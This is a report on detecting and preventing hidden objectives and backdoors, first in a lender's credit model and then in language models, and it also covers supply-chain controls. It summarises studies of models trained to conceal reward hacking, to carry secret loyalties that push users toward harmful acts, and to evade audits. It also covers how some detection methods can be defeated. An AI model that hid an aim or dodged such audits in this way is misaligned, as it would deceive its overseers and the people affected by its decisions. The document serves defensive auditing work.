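A model with no hidden objective can still become inaccurate when the world changes. In a recession, more borrowers default and their defaults are correlated. The z test treats defaults as independent, so it overstates the evidence against the model. Comparison with a reference model trained on the same past loans separates the effect of a recession from tampering. A recession makes both models underestimate defaults by about the same amount, while a hidden objective affects only the suspect model.

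The lender can also test the suspect model on the records used to train it. In a logistic regression with a constant and equal weights on all records, training makes the scores add up exactly to the number of defaults in the training table. If the table contains 2,000 defaults but the scores add up to 1,700, either something changed the objective, the records or the finished model, or training stopped too early. The recession cannot explain the gap, because the records predate it. The lender should take the outcomes for this check from its bank statements, because if the table was falsified, the scores would still add up to the false number of defaults.

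### Deliberate rebalancing

Developers often give rare outcomes more weight and do not always record that they did. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, notes that most of the earlier studies it reviewed had very unbalanced outcomes, but only some explicitly reported rebalancing.

An ordinary class weight shifts everyone's log-odds by about the same amount, as it did in the tumour models of van den Goorbergh and colleagues. An investigator can check for this pattern by estimating the shift separately in each group. If one borrower in five defaults, the weight that balances the classes is 4 and the expected shift is ln 4, or 1.39. A shift close to 1.39 in every group suggests rebalancing, but rebalancing would not explain a shift that occurs only among likely fee payers.

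Even a uniform shift can benefit someone. A party that wants more loans approved could overweight repaid loans and call it routine rebalancing. The lender should ask for a record, dated before the dispute, of the weighting decision and check whether anyone adjusted the approval threshold to account for it.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted applicants

The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the model alone decides who gets a loan, this mostly limits the test to low scores. If loan officers can overrule the model, it can also create a false gap between predicted and actual defaults. Suppose 1,000 applicants are correctly scored at 15%, and officers refuse 200 of them after interviews because they seem unreliable. If 35% of those 200 would have defaulted, only 10% of the other 800 default. The model predicted 120 defaults among those 800 and 80 occur,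 which gives a z of about −4 even though every score was right.

The investigator can avoid this by testing only loans that the software approved without human review. A better but more expensive check is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the lender would normally refuse. With the lender's costs of 1 and 4, a loan to someone with a 30% chance of default loses half a unit on average, so a hundred such loans would lose 50 units, less than 1% of the profit on the 10,000 invented applicants.

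Lenders see repayment outcomes only for the applicants they approve, so tampering that lowers risk scores is easier to detect than tampering that raises them. When somebody halved the weight of defaulters with earlier missed payments, the lender approved 800 applicants from that group. The model predicted 103 defaults among them, but 180 would be expected, and the lender can detect the gap as the loans default. The commission scheme raises scores instead. An applicant with a 15% chance of default and an 80% chance of taking a more expensive loan gets a score of 20.9%, and the lender refuses. There is then no repayment outcome to show that the score was too high, so random approvals are especially useful when the suspected party profits from refusals.

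### Ordinary disagreement between honest models

Two models without a hidden objective can give the same applicant different scores because they started from different random numbers or trained on different samples of loans. Some of these differences will favour the suspected beneficiary by chance. The standard error that statistical software reports for the slope b does not fully account for this, because it treats each applicant's error as independent, while a single chance difference in training can shift thousands of scores together.

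To judge whether the suspect model's slope in the beneficiary regression is unusually large, the investigator trains 19 models on the declared objective, each with a different random seed and a fresh sample of loans as large as the suspect's training set. The investigator then reruns the regression with each model in place of the suspect. If the suspect was trained only on the declared objective, all 20 slopes come from roughly the same distribution, and the chance that the suspect's is the largest is about one in 20. With 199 models, it is about one in 200. Retraining this many times is easy for a lender's regression model but too expensive for a large neural network.

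The 19 models should have the same features and form as the suspect model, so that they share its unintended limitations. A three-parameter formula may underestimate the risk of likely fee payers because it has no feature that captures their situation, and all 19 models would do the same. But somebody may have left that feature out on purpose, so the investigator also has to train models that include it and ask who decided to omit it.

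## Looking for hidden aims inside large models

An auditor can compare a credit model's scores with what borrowers later did, but there is rarely one correct answer to compare with a large language model's text. Suppose the lender's fee collector also supplies a chat assistant for borrowers. The assistant could answer almost every question properly, but encourage borrowers to put off paying if they mention being short of money near the due date. If one conversation in 10,000 meets that condition, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a reviewer who reads it may see only poor advice.

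An investigator can also question the model, search its training data, or examine its parameters and activations (the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing an input). Researchers test these methods on models they have trained to have a hidden aim, so they know what the methods should find.

### An auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test with human investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal this aim. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams that did not know the aim found it.

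The investigators did not all have the same access to the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the study and reports that direct questions never revealed the aim under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders could reveal it. They break a model's activations into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic.

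Four teams and one model are too few to establish how often an audit would succeed. The same people also cannot play again once they know the answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as needed. They made versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

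The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further, again in two ways. One trained the model to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the other also penalised its earlier answers that had revealed the behaviour. With four training combinations for each of the 14 behaviours, there were 56 models in total.

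The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a suspect model and use at most one additional tool. It then named ten possible hidden behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right. The study compared chat alone with 12 tools, running the agent 16 times on each model with each. These are some of the overall results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
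| A helper model writes many texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the suspect writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the first words of many of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Shifting the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the agent did no better with the three most successful techniques than with chat alone. It often failed to use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, the agent never tried it.

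The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and then on examples of discreet answers, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations and penalised for disclosing their behaviour. The documents describe the model's behaviour, so the model can repeat those descriptions, especially when asked to continue a text, whereas demonstrations only provide examples of the behaviour. For the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

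Someone who secretly adds a term to the objective rewards certain outputs without having to describe the aim in writing. The resulting model is probably closer to those trained on demonstrations, so the higher success rates are a poor guide to this kind of tampering.

Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped a lot. The agent found one model's secret bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. But the autoencoder helped little overall, partly because the agent missed what the evidence meant. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles.

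Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from October 2025, and a current model would probably make better use of the same tools. A more lasting limitation is that every model tested had a hidden behaviour and the agent always had to make ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### A loyalty to one person

A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that favours a particular person, company or state. Lamerton and Roger trained one into Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged users to take harmful action when acting on the users' extreme views would benefit a certain politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

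The training data included refusals in similar conversations that lacked the extreme views or concerned another politician. In new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time at the three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the condition and at most 1% of those about a different politician. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals, these rates were 22% and 19%, so the refusals made the loyalty much harder to find by accident.

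The researchers then tried five questioning techniques. They asked the model directly, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of a supposedly private plan, had it continue plain text, and had it write the user's messages. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge. None detected the loyalty when the auditor knew only that secret loyalties exist, or even when the auditor knew what condition activated it.

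Once the auditor knew the politician's name, detection rates ranged from 0% to 17%. Direct questions did best, with 10% to 17% at the three sizes, while the private plan produced no detections. The samples are small, and no detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

Petri, which holds longer conversations, did not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals until the researchers gave it both the name and the condition. It then elicited the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest original model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. An auditor who tested only the suspect model could therefore have mistaken a general willingness to agree with extremists for loyalty to one politician.

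Changing only the beneficiary gave clearer evidence, as in the paired tests of a credit model. When both facts were known, the five questioning techniques drew out the behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others. It is hard to know which names to try, and testing 20 politicians under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

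Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary chat and trained a new 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appeared when the condition was met | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, actually poisoned | Precision |
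|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The last precision figure is based on three conversations, so one different rating would have changed it greatly. Even so, one correct detection would be enough to start an investigation, and using the monitor did not require a guess about who might benefit.

This loyalty was unusually easy to find in the data, because there were tens of thousands of poisoned conversations and they openly encouraged extreme acts. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, trained the same way for comparison, worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor, and a random sample of 100 training documents would almost certainly include none of them.

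### Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoint

Companies usually adapt an existing model, so an investigator may have a checkpoint from before the suspected tampering. Subtracting the checkpoint's parameters from those of the suspect model shows what the later training changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the main directions of that change and flags inputs whose activations align unusually strongly with them.

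The method detected the backdoor perfectly in each of five tampered language models. When the researchers analysed the finished parameters without subtracting the earlier ones, the method still caught every triggered prompt for two models, but only 41% for a third and less than 7% for the other two. It also flagged about 10% of ordinary prompts in this test. Without the earlier checkpoint, what the model had learned before could mask the tampering.

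A comparison can sometimes reveal the trigger itself. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) scored every token, a word or piece of a word, by how strongly the changed parameters respond to it. The raw scores were nearly useless, because two harmless adaptations of the same model produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each score with those from a few harmless adaptations:

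z = (score in the suspect − average score in harmless models) / standard deviation in harmless models

The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. In one model, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

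The method finds a trace of the trigger but not the whole mechanism. After Khilar restored all the examined parameters to their earlier values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites a related parameter test whose AUC for telling tampered models from clean ones fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on parameters, activations and outputs on the same tampered 4-billion-parameter models. Each method produced ranked lists of tokens. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good list has "whale" near the top. The best method, based on parameters, put a word that pointed to the tampering in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. Unlike the researchers, who knew which words to look for, an investigator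 would have to recognise them in the list.

Their control models show that an investigator could easily misread such a list. When they trained a model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers, one of the parameter methods ranked the trigger just as high. The high rank meant that the model had learned to recognise the phrase, which may happen for harmless reasons, so an investigator still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that some evasions defeated comparisons of outputs and activations, others defeated comparisons of parameters, and no single method resisted both kinds.

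The earlier checkpoint also has to be clean. If a supplier tampered with the model before publishing it, both versions contain the hidden behaviour, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the evidence.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to recognise something in a model's activations, such as that the model is about to follow its backdoor. It does not need an earlier checkpoint. Lamerton and Roger cite a study in which simple probes detected backdoored language models, but consider it an open question whether such probes would work on a model trained to deceive. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a probe requires a hypothesis about the behaviour. The lender, for example, would have to suspect its chat assistant of encouraging late payment before it could train a probe to recognise that.

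### Signatures in the final layer

An investigator with only the finished model can look for parameters that seem out of place. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, found such parameters in small networks that classify images. Each network's last layer has one row of parameters for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". The layer multiplies each row by the image's features, which are never negative, and the network picks the class with the highest total.

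In ordinary training, examples of a class raise the weights in that class's row and lower those in the other rows. To make a model classify every triggered image as a dog, an attacker must label poisoned images of cats, cars and everything else "dog". Training on these images raises the "dog" row's weights for the features of every class, so the row's average becomes unusually high.

Fields and colleagues measured this with a standard test for a single outlier:

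Q = (highest row average − second highest) / (highest row average − lowest)

If five rows have averages of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, Q is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. Changing the last average to 0.06 raises Q to 0.05/0.08, or 0.63. For backdoors triggered by a small coloured shape, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the tampered models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The test needs no data and almost no computing time.

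It would not help the lender. With only two classes, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", the second-highest row is also the lowest, so Q is always 1. A tilt also has no trigger that must overcome every other class, so we have no reason to expect the pattern.

The signature has not carried over well to language models. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, plotted the last-layer parameters of nine tampered models that look for defects or duplicates in programs. The row for the attacker's chosen class showed no shift, even when only the last layer had been trained. They suggest that larger models spread the change over more parameters and that the triggers, such as a harmless extra line of code, require only small changes.

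A programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, reached a similar conclusion after several years of work on many kinds of model. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), finds that parameter analysis is fast and works best on small models when the investigator has known models for reference, but is much less effective on large, complex ones. One simple classifier of parameters had an AUC of 0.96 or more in four of six rounds, but 0.52, hardly better than guessing, in a round on object detection.

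On larger models, the programme had more success with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. This takes far more computing power but gives the investigator a trigger to test. Finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it, because ordinary training can also produce exploitable shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans".

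### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors provably cannot be detected by any practical inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

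The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. Write T for a test that answers "tampered" or "clean". For every efficient T, the difference

| Pr[T answers "tampered" for a tampered model] − Pr[T answers "tampered" for an honest model] |

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the problem gets larger. A test that always answers "tampered" catches every backdoor but also accuses every honest model, so its difference is zero.

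"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, which differ in what the investigator can see. The first applies to any classifier, but only if the investigator can do no more than submit inputs and see outputs. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the tampered and original models differ is as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes, as does most of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An investigator who can read the model's parameters might still notice the part that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it.

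The second result holds even if the investigator sees every parameter and all the training data, but it covers only two kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose parameters are random numbers that training never adjusts. The company follows the training procedure exactly and cheats only when drawing those numbers, which look random but contain a pattern that the key exploits. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable, involving either lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or hidden structure in random graphs.

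These conditions leave out most real models, whose hidden layers change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second kind of backdoor could survive such training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that the result holds only for very specific algorithms. It uses obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell how it works, to extend the idea to other networks. But this requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) considers the method far from practical.

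Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for deep networks. Their tampered and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The result has three conditions:

- The first layer consists of fixed random numbers and reduces n inputs to a much smaller number, m.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much.
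- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The difference between the two distributions is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing 10,000 inputs (n) to 100 (m) gives a difference of at most roughly 0.1, so by this measure a test could beat guessing by at most about ten percentage points. The key lets its holder find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently.

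The same paper identifies a weakness in the 2022 work. Someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as those the key provides, so the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, even though it is undetectable.

Both full-inspection results are also limited because they assume an attacker who controls the random numbers. An attacker who only poisons the data must rely on ordinary training to teach the model which inputs count as triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a trigger rule taught only through labels cannot have cryptographic protection. If the training procedure can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the attacker's model is wrong on at most 5% of triggered inputs and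 5% of ordinary ones, the defender's copy of the rule will meet the same limits. Poisoning also cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

Kaneko confirmed this pattern on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The backdoor and the defender's reconstruction both worked when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance level when it was cryptographically hard. But the theorem assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggered or not, perhaps from an earlier incident. It does not cover how to get them or how to discover that a backdoor exists.

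The undetectability theorems also do not show that a tilt can be hidden. An undetectable backdoor must leave the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged, so the inputs that trigger it must be vanishingly rare in normal use. The late-fee term lowers the scores of ordinary applicants, so a calibration test can detect it once enough loans have matured.

Even for the special networks, the owner can prevent the attack by controlling the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proof of correct training is not enough if the trainer chose the random numbers. In the replay audit designed by Su and colleagues, the owner publishes the random seeds before training, so the trainer can't choose them.

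### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A model's owner can sometimes disable a backdoor without first detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. This stops a backdoor from working if it depends on a change to the input that is much smaller than the noise. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that survives it.

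*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a different method and illustrates it with a faulty adding program. Suppose the program gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. The u cancels out, and the answer is right if all three calculations are, which happens about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program gets x + y wrong when asked directly.

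The method works on a predictive model if the true outcomes follow a pattern that links the outcome for one input to the outcomes for others. The 2024 paper proves this for outcomes close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for yes-or-no outcomes that depend mostly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The owner queries the model at random points and combines the answers, without inspecting the parameters. This works even if the model is malicious, as long as it is accurate on average. An error that affected most applicants would remain, because most answers to the random queries would be wrong too.

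No such formula describes the right answer to an open-ended question, so these proofs do not apply to a chat assistant. For neural networks in general, Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely as an unsolved problem. The methods tested in the IARPA programme could weaken a backdoor, but a defender could not be sure that it was gone. If the lender still has trustworthy data and code, it would do better to discard a suspect model and train a new one.

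## Supply-chain controls that limit tampering

A lender that discards a suspect model and trains a new one has to stop the same person from tampering with the replacement. The easiest controls limit who can change the objective, and a small company can adopt them in a few days. Hashes, signatures and provenance records can then protect an approved objective from later changes, but they are of little use if the lender approved a bad one.

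### One short file for the objective

The lender should first collect everything that defines the objective in one file that a credit manager can read in a few minutes. For the default model, it might look like this:

| Setting | Approved value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to predict | Default on the loan | Defaults cost the lender money |
| Loss | Log loss, summed over all loans | The lender needs accurate probabilities |
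| Sample weights | 1 for every loan | The table contains all past loans, not a sample |
| Class weights | None | A class weight would distort the probabilities |
| Sampling | Every loan once per pass | Drawing some loans more often would act as a weight |
| Other terms | None | The model has no other purpose |
| Threshold | Refuse above 20% | A default loses four times what a repaid loan earns |

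The threshold belongs in the file too, because changing it can alter the same decisions as changing a weight.

The training code should take its settings from this file and stop if it receives a weight from anywhere else. Every code change should also trigger a test that the total loss on the four example loans is still 2.870. Adding the collector's late-fee term would make this test fail. Anyone who can edit the test could change the expected total, so the test needs the same protection as the file.

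### A second person to approve changes

Next, the lender should configure its version-control system to require a second person's approval for any change to the objective file, the loss code or the test. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering. The highest level of its source-code track requires two trusted people to review every change to the protected version.

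SLSA's developers illustrate the benefit of a second reviewer with an attack on SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency platform. A contractor with access to the code added a change that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor, and SLSA's developers think a second reviewer could have caught it. This is plausible, but they are judging a blatant theft in hindsight. A weight of 0.5 for defaulters with earlier missed payments looks much more like ordinary tuning. A reviewer who sees it among hundreds of lines of code may let it through, but it is harder to miss in a seven-line file where the approved value is 1.

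If both approvers work for the fee collector, the second approval adds little, so the lender should appoint at least one of them. If a developer approves a change written by their own coding agent, only one person has looked at it, so the lender should also require someone else's approval.

### Keeping approval away from those who profit

At Practice Fusion, the chief medical officer approved adding extended-release opioids to the menu. A second person had therefore approved the change, but that person worked for the company selling the sponsorship.

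The lender should not give approval rights to anyone whose pay, budget or sales could benefit from skewed predictions. The collector may train the model and propose changes, but a credit-risk employee with no stake in fee income should approve them. The lender's own sales manager also has a conflict of interest, because extra weight on repaid loans would get more applicants approved.

US bank regulators call this kind of review "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than the bank's organisational structure. That makes sense for honest mistakes, which a skilled colleague can find. But I would insist on formal independence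 where somebody may be hiding an aim, because even a rigorous reviewer has a reason to keep quiet if they profit from that aim.

Executives can often override security controls and explain away unusual access, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). An emergency override should therefore require two people as well.

### A log that its authors cannot edit

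The lender should record who made each change, who approved it, the old and new values, and the reason. The system should immediately copy each record to storage that the developers and their administrators do not control, such as a system run by internal audit.

Hashes can make later edits to the log visible. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same value. With a common type, SHA-256, the result is 64 characters long, whether the file holds one loan or a billion. To protect a log, the software calculates a hash for each entry that also covers the previous hash:

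hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 40 of 100 in a hash-chained log, its hash changes, and so does every later hash up to h₁₀₀. An auditor who kept the original h₁₀₀ will notice. Without that outside copy, an administrator could edit the entry, recalculate the later hashes and leave a log that looks consistent.

### Hashes, signatures and signed provenance

The same limitation applies to data and model files, because a hidden party who can replace both a file and its recorded hash leaves no mismatch to find. A digital signature addresses this with two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. Signing software produces the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature for a different file.

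In the lender's case, the process could work as follows:

1. The data team checks the training table against the source records, calculates its hash and signs it.
2. Two people approve the code and the objective file. The version-control system identifies the approved version by a hash that covers every file in it.
3. The training platform fetches the table, code and settings and recalculates their hashes. If a hash or signature does not match, it refuses to start.
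4. When training ends, the platform writes a provenance record with the hashes of the inputs and the finished model, and any options that somebody typed in at the start. It signs the record with a key that the training code cannot reach.
5. An authorised employee signs the model files for release.
6. Before scoring any applicants, the lending software checks the model's hash and signature, and checks that the provenance record lists the approved table, code and settings. It repeats the hash check regularly.

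The provenance record is the main protection against an insider who can start training runs. The model's signature shows who released it, but not what went into it. The platform has to write the record because a developer who wrote it could leave the hidden weight out of it.

A signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but the signer may not have read the file, and the objective in it may be unacceptable. The person checking the signature also has to decide which signers to trust. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a free signing tool whose command for checking a model includes the expected signer's identity. Without that identity, a signature from a stranger's account would pass.

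### Model signing in 2026

A large model can consist of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing software calculates a hash for each file and lists the hashes in a manifest. A signature on the manifest covers the whole model.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a shared method for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025. It works with models of any format or size, and companies can sign with their own keys, with certificates or through Sigstore. OpenSSF's *Advancing Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still promoting version 1.0 in January 2026. *From Model to Trust* (2025), a SciPy conference talk, extended the method to datasets. The lender would need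 this extension to sign its training table.

Some large publishers have adopted model signing. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification since March 2025 to sign all of its own models in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NGC and Google's model-sharing site Kaggle have both integrated the specification. But Google and NVIDIA also helped to develop it. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, who wrote *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), work for those two companies and the security firm HiddenLayer. Adoption by Google and NVIDIA is therefore weak evidence of adoption in the rest of the industry. A signature also protects only the users who check it, and the number of signed models does not show how many users do.

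### SLSA and bills of materials

SLSA grades the process that turns source code into a finished product. For the lender, that process is a training run.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Honest mistakes, since the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Tampering after the run |
| 3 | The platform isolates runs from each other and keeps the signing key away from them | Tampering during the run, including by insiders |

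SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added levels for source code, including two-person review, while tracks for build environments and dependencies were still in development (SLSA, 2025). The standard requires the platform to make only a best effort to list a run's dependencies, so a provenance record can meet the standard and still omit a library or the training table. The lender should therefore require a complete list before release.

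A bill of materials lists what a product contains. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes AI systems as assemblies of other people's models, datasets, adapters (small add-ons to a model) and software packages, which automated systems download and combine. A bill of materials for AI would list these parts. SLSA's developers compare a bill of materials to a food ingredient label, and their own specification to the hygiene rules that make the label credible.

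A bill of materials is most useful after somebody discovers a compromised component. When two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework were discovered in November 2026, a company with good bills of materials could have searched them for affected systems. But a bill of materials would not normally expose the late-fee term. It might correctly name the training table, the libraries and the lender's own loss code without showing that the loss code contains an additional term.

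Practice is well behind the specifications. In October 2026, the programme for an OpenSSF conference (OpenSSF, 2026) included a talk on AI models that "remain outside" SLSA and software bills of materials. The gaps it listed included unsigned models, training environments that nobody can verify, and pipeline histories that people can alter without detection. The speakers had connected existing tools to cover these gaps in a working system, so the lender would need to assemble existing tools rather than invent new ones.

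### One weight in the lender's pipeline

Suppose a developer at the collector wants to add the late-fee term with a weight of 2. The obvious way is to change "Other terms" in the objective file from "None" to "Late-fee adjustment, weight 2". The version-control system blocks the change until the lender's reviewer approves it. The reviewer asks why a model that predicts defaults needs a late-fee term, gets no good answer and rejects the change.

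If the reviewer approves the altered file instead, no later control will stop it. The platform trains on the file and writes an accurate, tamper-proof provenance record, the release manager signs the tilted model, and every hash matches. The record would still help an investigator, since it identifies the developer and the reviewer.

The developer could also introduce the term by other routes:

| Route | What fails to stop it | What stops it |
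|---|---|---|
| An option typed in when the run starts | Approval of the file, the four-loan test, the hashes of code and data | The provenance check, because nobody approved the option |
| Extra and relabelled records, added after the data team signed the table | Approval of the file | The hash check before training |
| The same records, added before the data team signed | Every control, if the data team misses them | Nothing later; only a comparison with bank statements would find them |
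| A tampered official release of a shared library | Approval of the file, the library's own signature | The four-loan test, if the library computes the loss |
| A different model file, swapped in after training | Approval and all checks on the inputs | The check of the model's hash and signature, unless the intruder also has the key |

If the tampered library works below the loss code, as the malicious extension for ONNX Runtime did, the four-loan test will pass too. Only a replay with separately obtained software is likely to expose the tampering. The table also holds only if the training platform's provenance records are accurate. A collector that runs the platform can falsify those records, so the lender should run the platform itself or pay an unconnected company to do so.

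### Terms for suppliers

A dishonest supplier can put a bad objective through all of these controls and sign the result. SLSA's developers acknowledge this, citing SpySheriff, a malicious program sold as anti-spyware, and they offer no solution when such a supplier's source code is closed. They do suggest that customers write SLSA into contracts or require certification by an outside auditor. Customers can then know that the supplier follows a careful process, but not whose interests the objective serves.

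I would add terms that deal with those interests directly:

- The lender approves the objective, and the supplier may not change it without written consent.
- The supplier discloses everyone who pays it, or shares revenue with it, in connection with the model's decisions. It updates this list whenever it changes.
- Someone with no financial link to the supplier or its sponsors approves the objective before release. If this person resigns or loses access to information, no further changes go live.
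- The supplier keeps the data, code, settings, random seeds, saved models and logs, and hands them over on request.
- The lender may retrain the model itself or have another company do so, and the supplier grants the licences and provides the files for this.

Purdue's contract with Practice Fusion showed that a general promise of good behaviour is not enough. A list of sponsors is more useful because an auditor can compare it with the supplier's accounts. The rule about resignations is there because of the loss of the oversight organisation in the Practice Fusion case.

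The right to retrain is most useful for a small model such as the lender's regression. The lender should retrain the model once at the start of the contract, because a missing file is easiest to discover then. The supplier of a large proprietary model will probably refuse to grant this right. The Federal Reserve guidance recognises that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, and recommends that they keep comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes.

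### What the IAPS paper recommends

Banerjee and Aarne focus on the most advanced general-purpose models and consider foreign governments the most likely attackers, but much of their infrastructure advice would also suit a lender. They recommend regularly comparing the hash of the running model with that of the approved one, and requiring several people to approve any deployment or dataset change. They also recommend keeping training data on storage that nobody can overwrite and logging every filter and transformation. To test whether the filters work, they suggest planting known bad records. The lender could do this by adding a few false repayments to a copy of the collector's next delivery.

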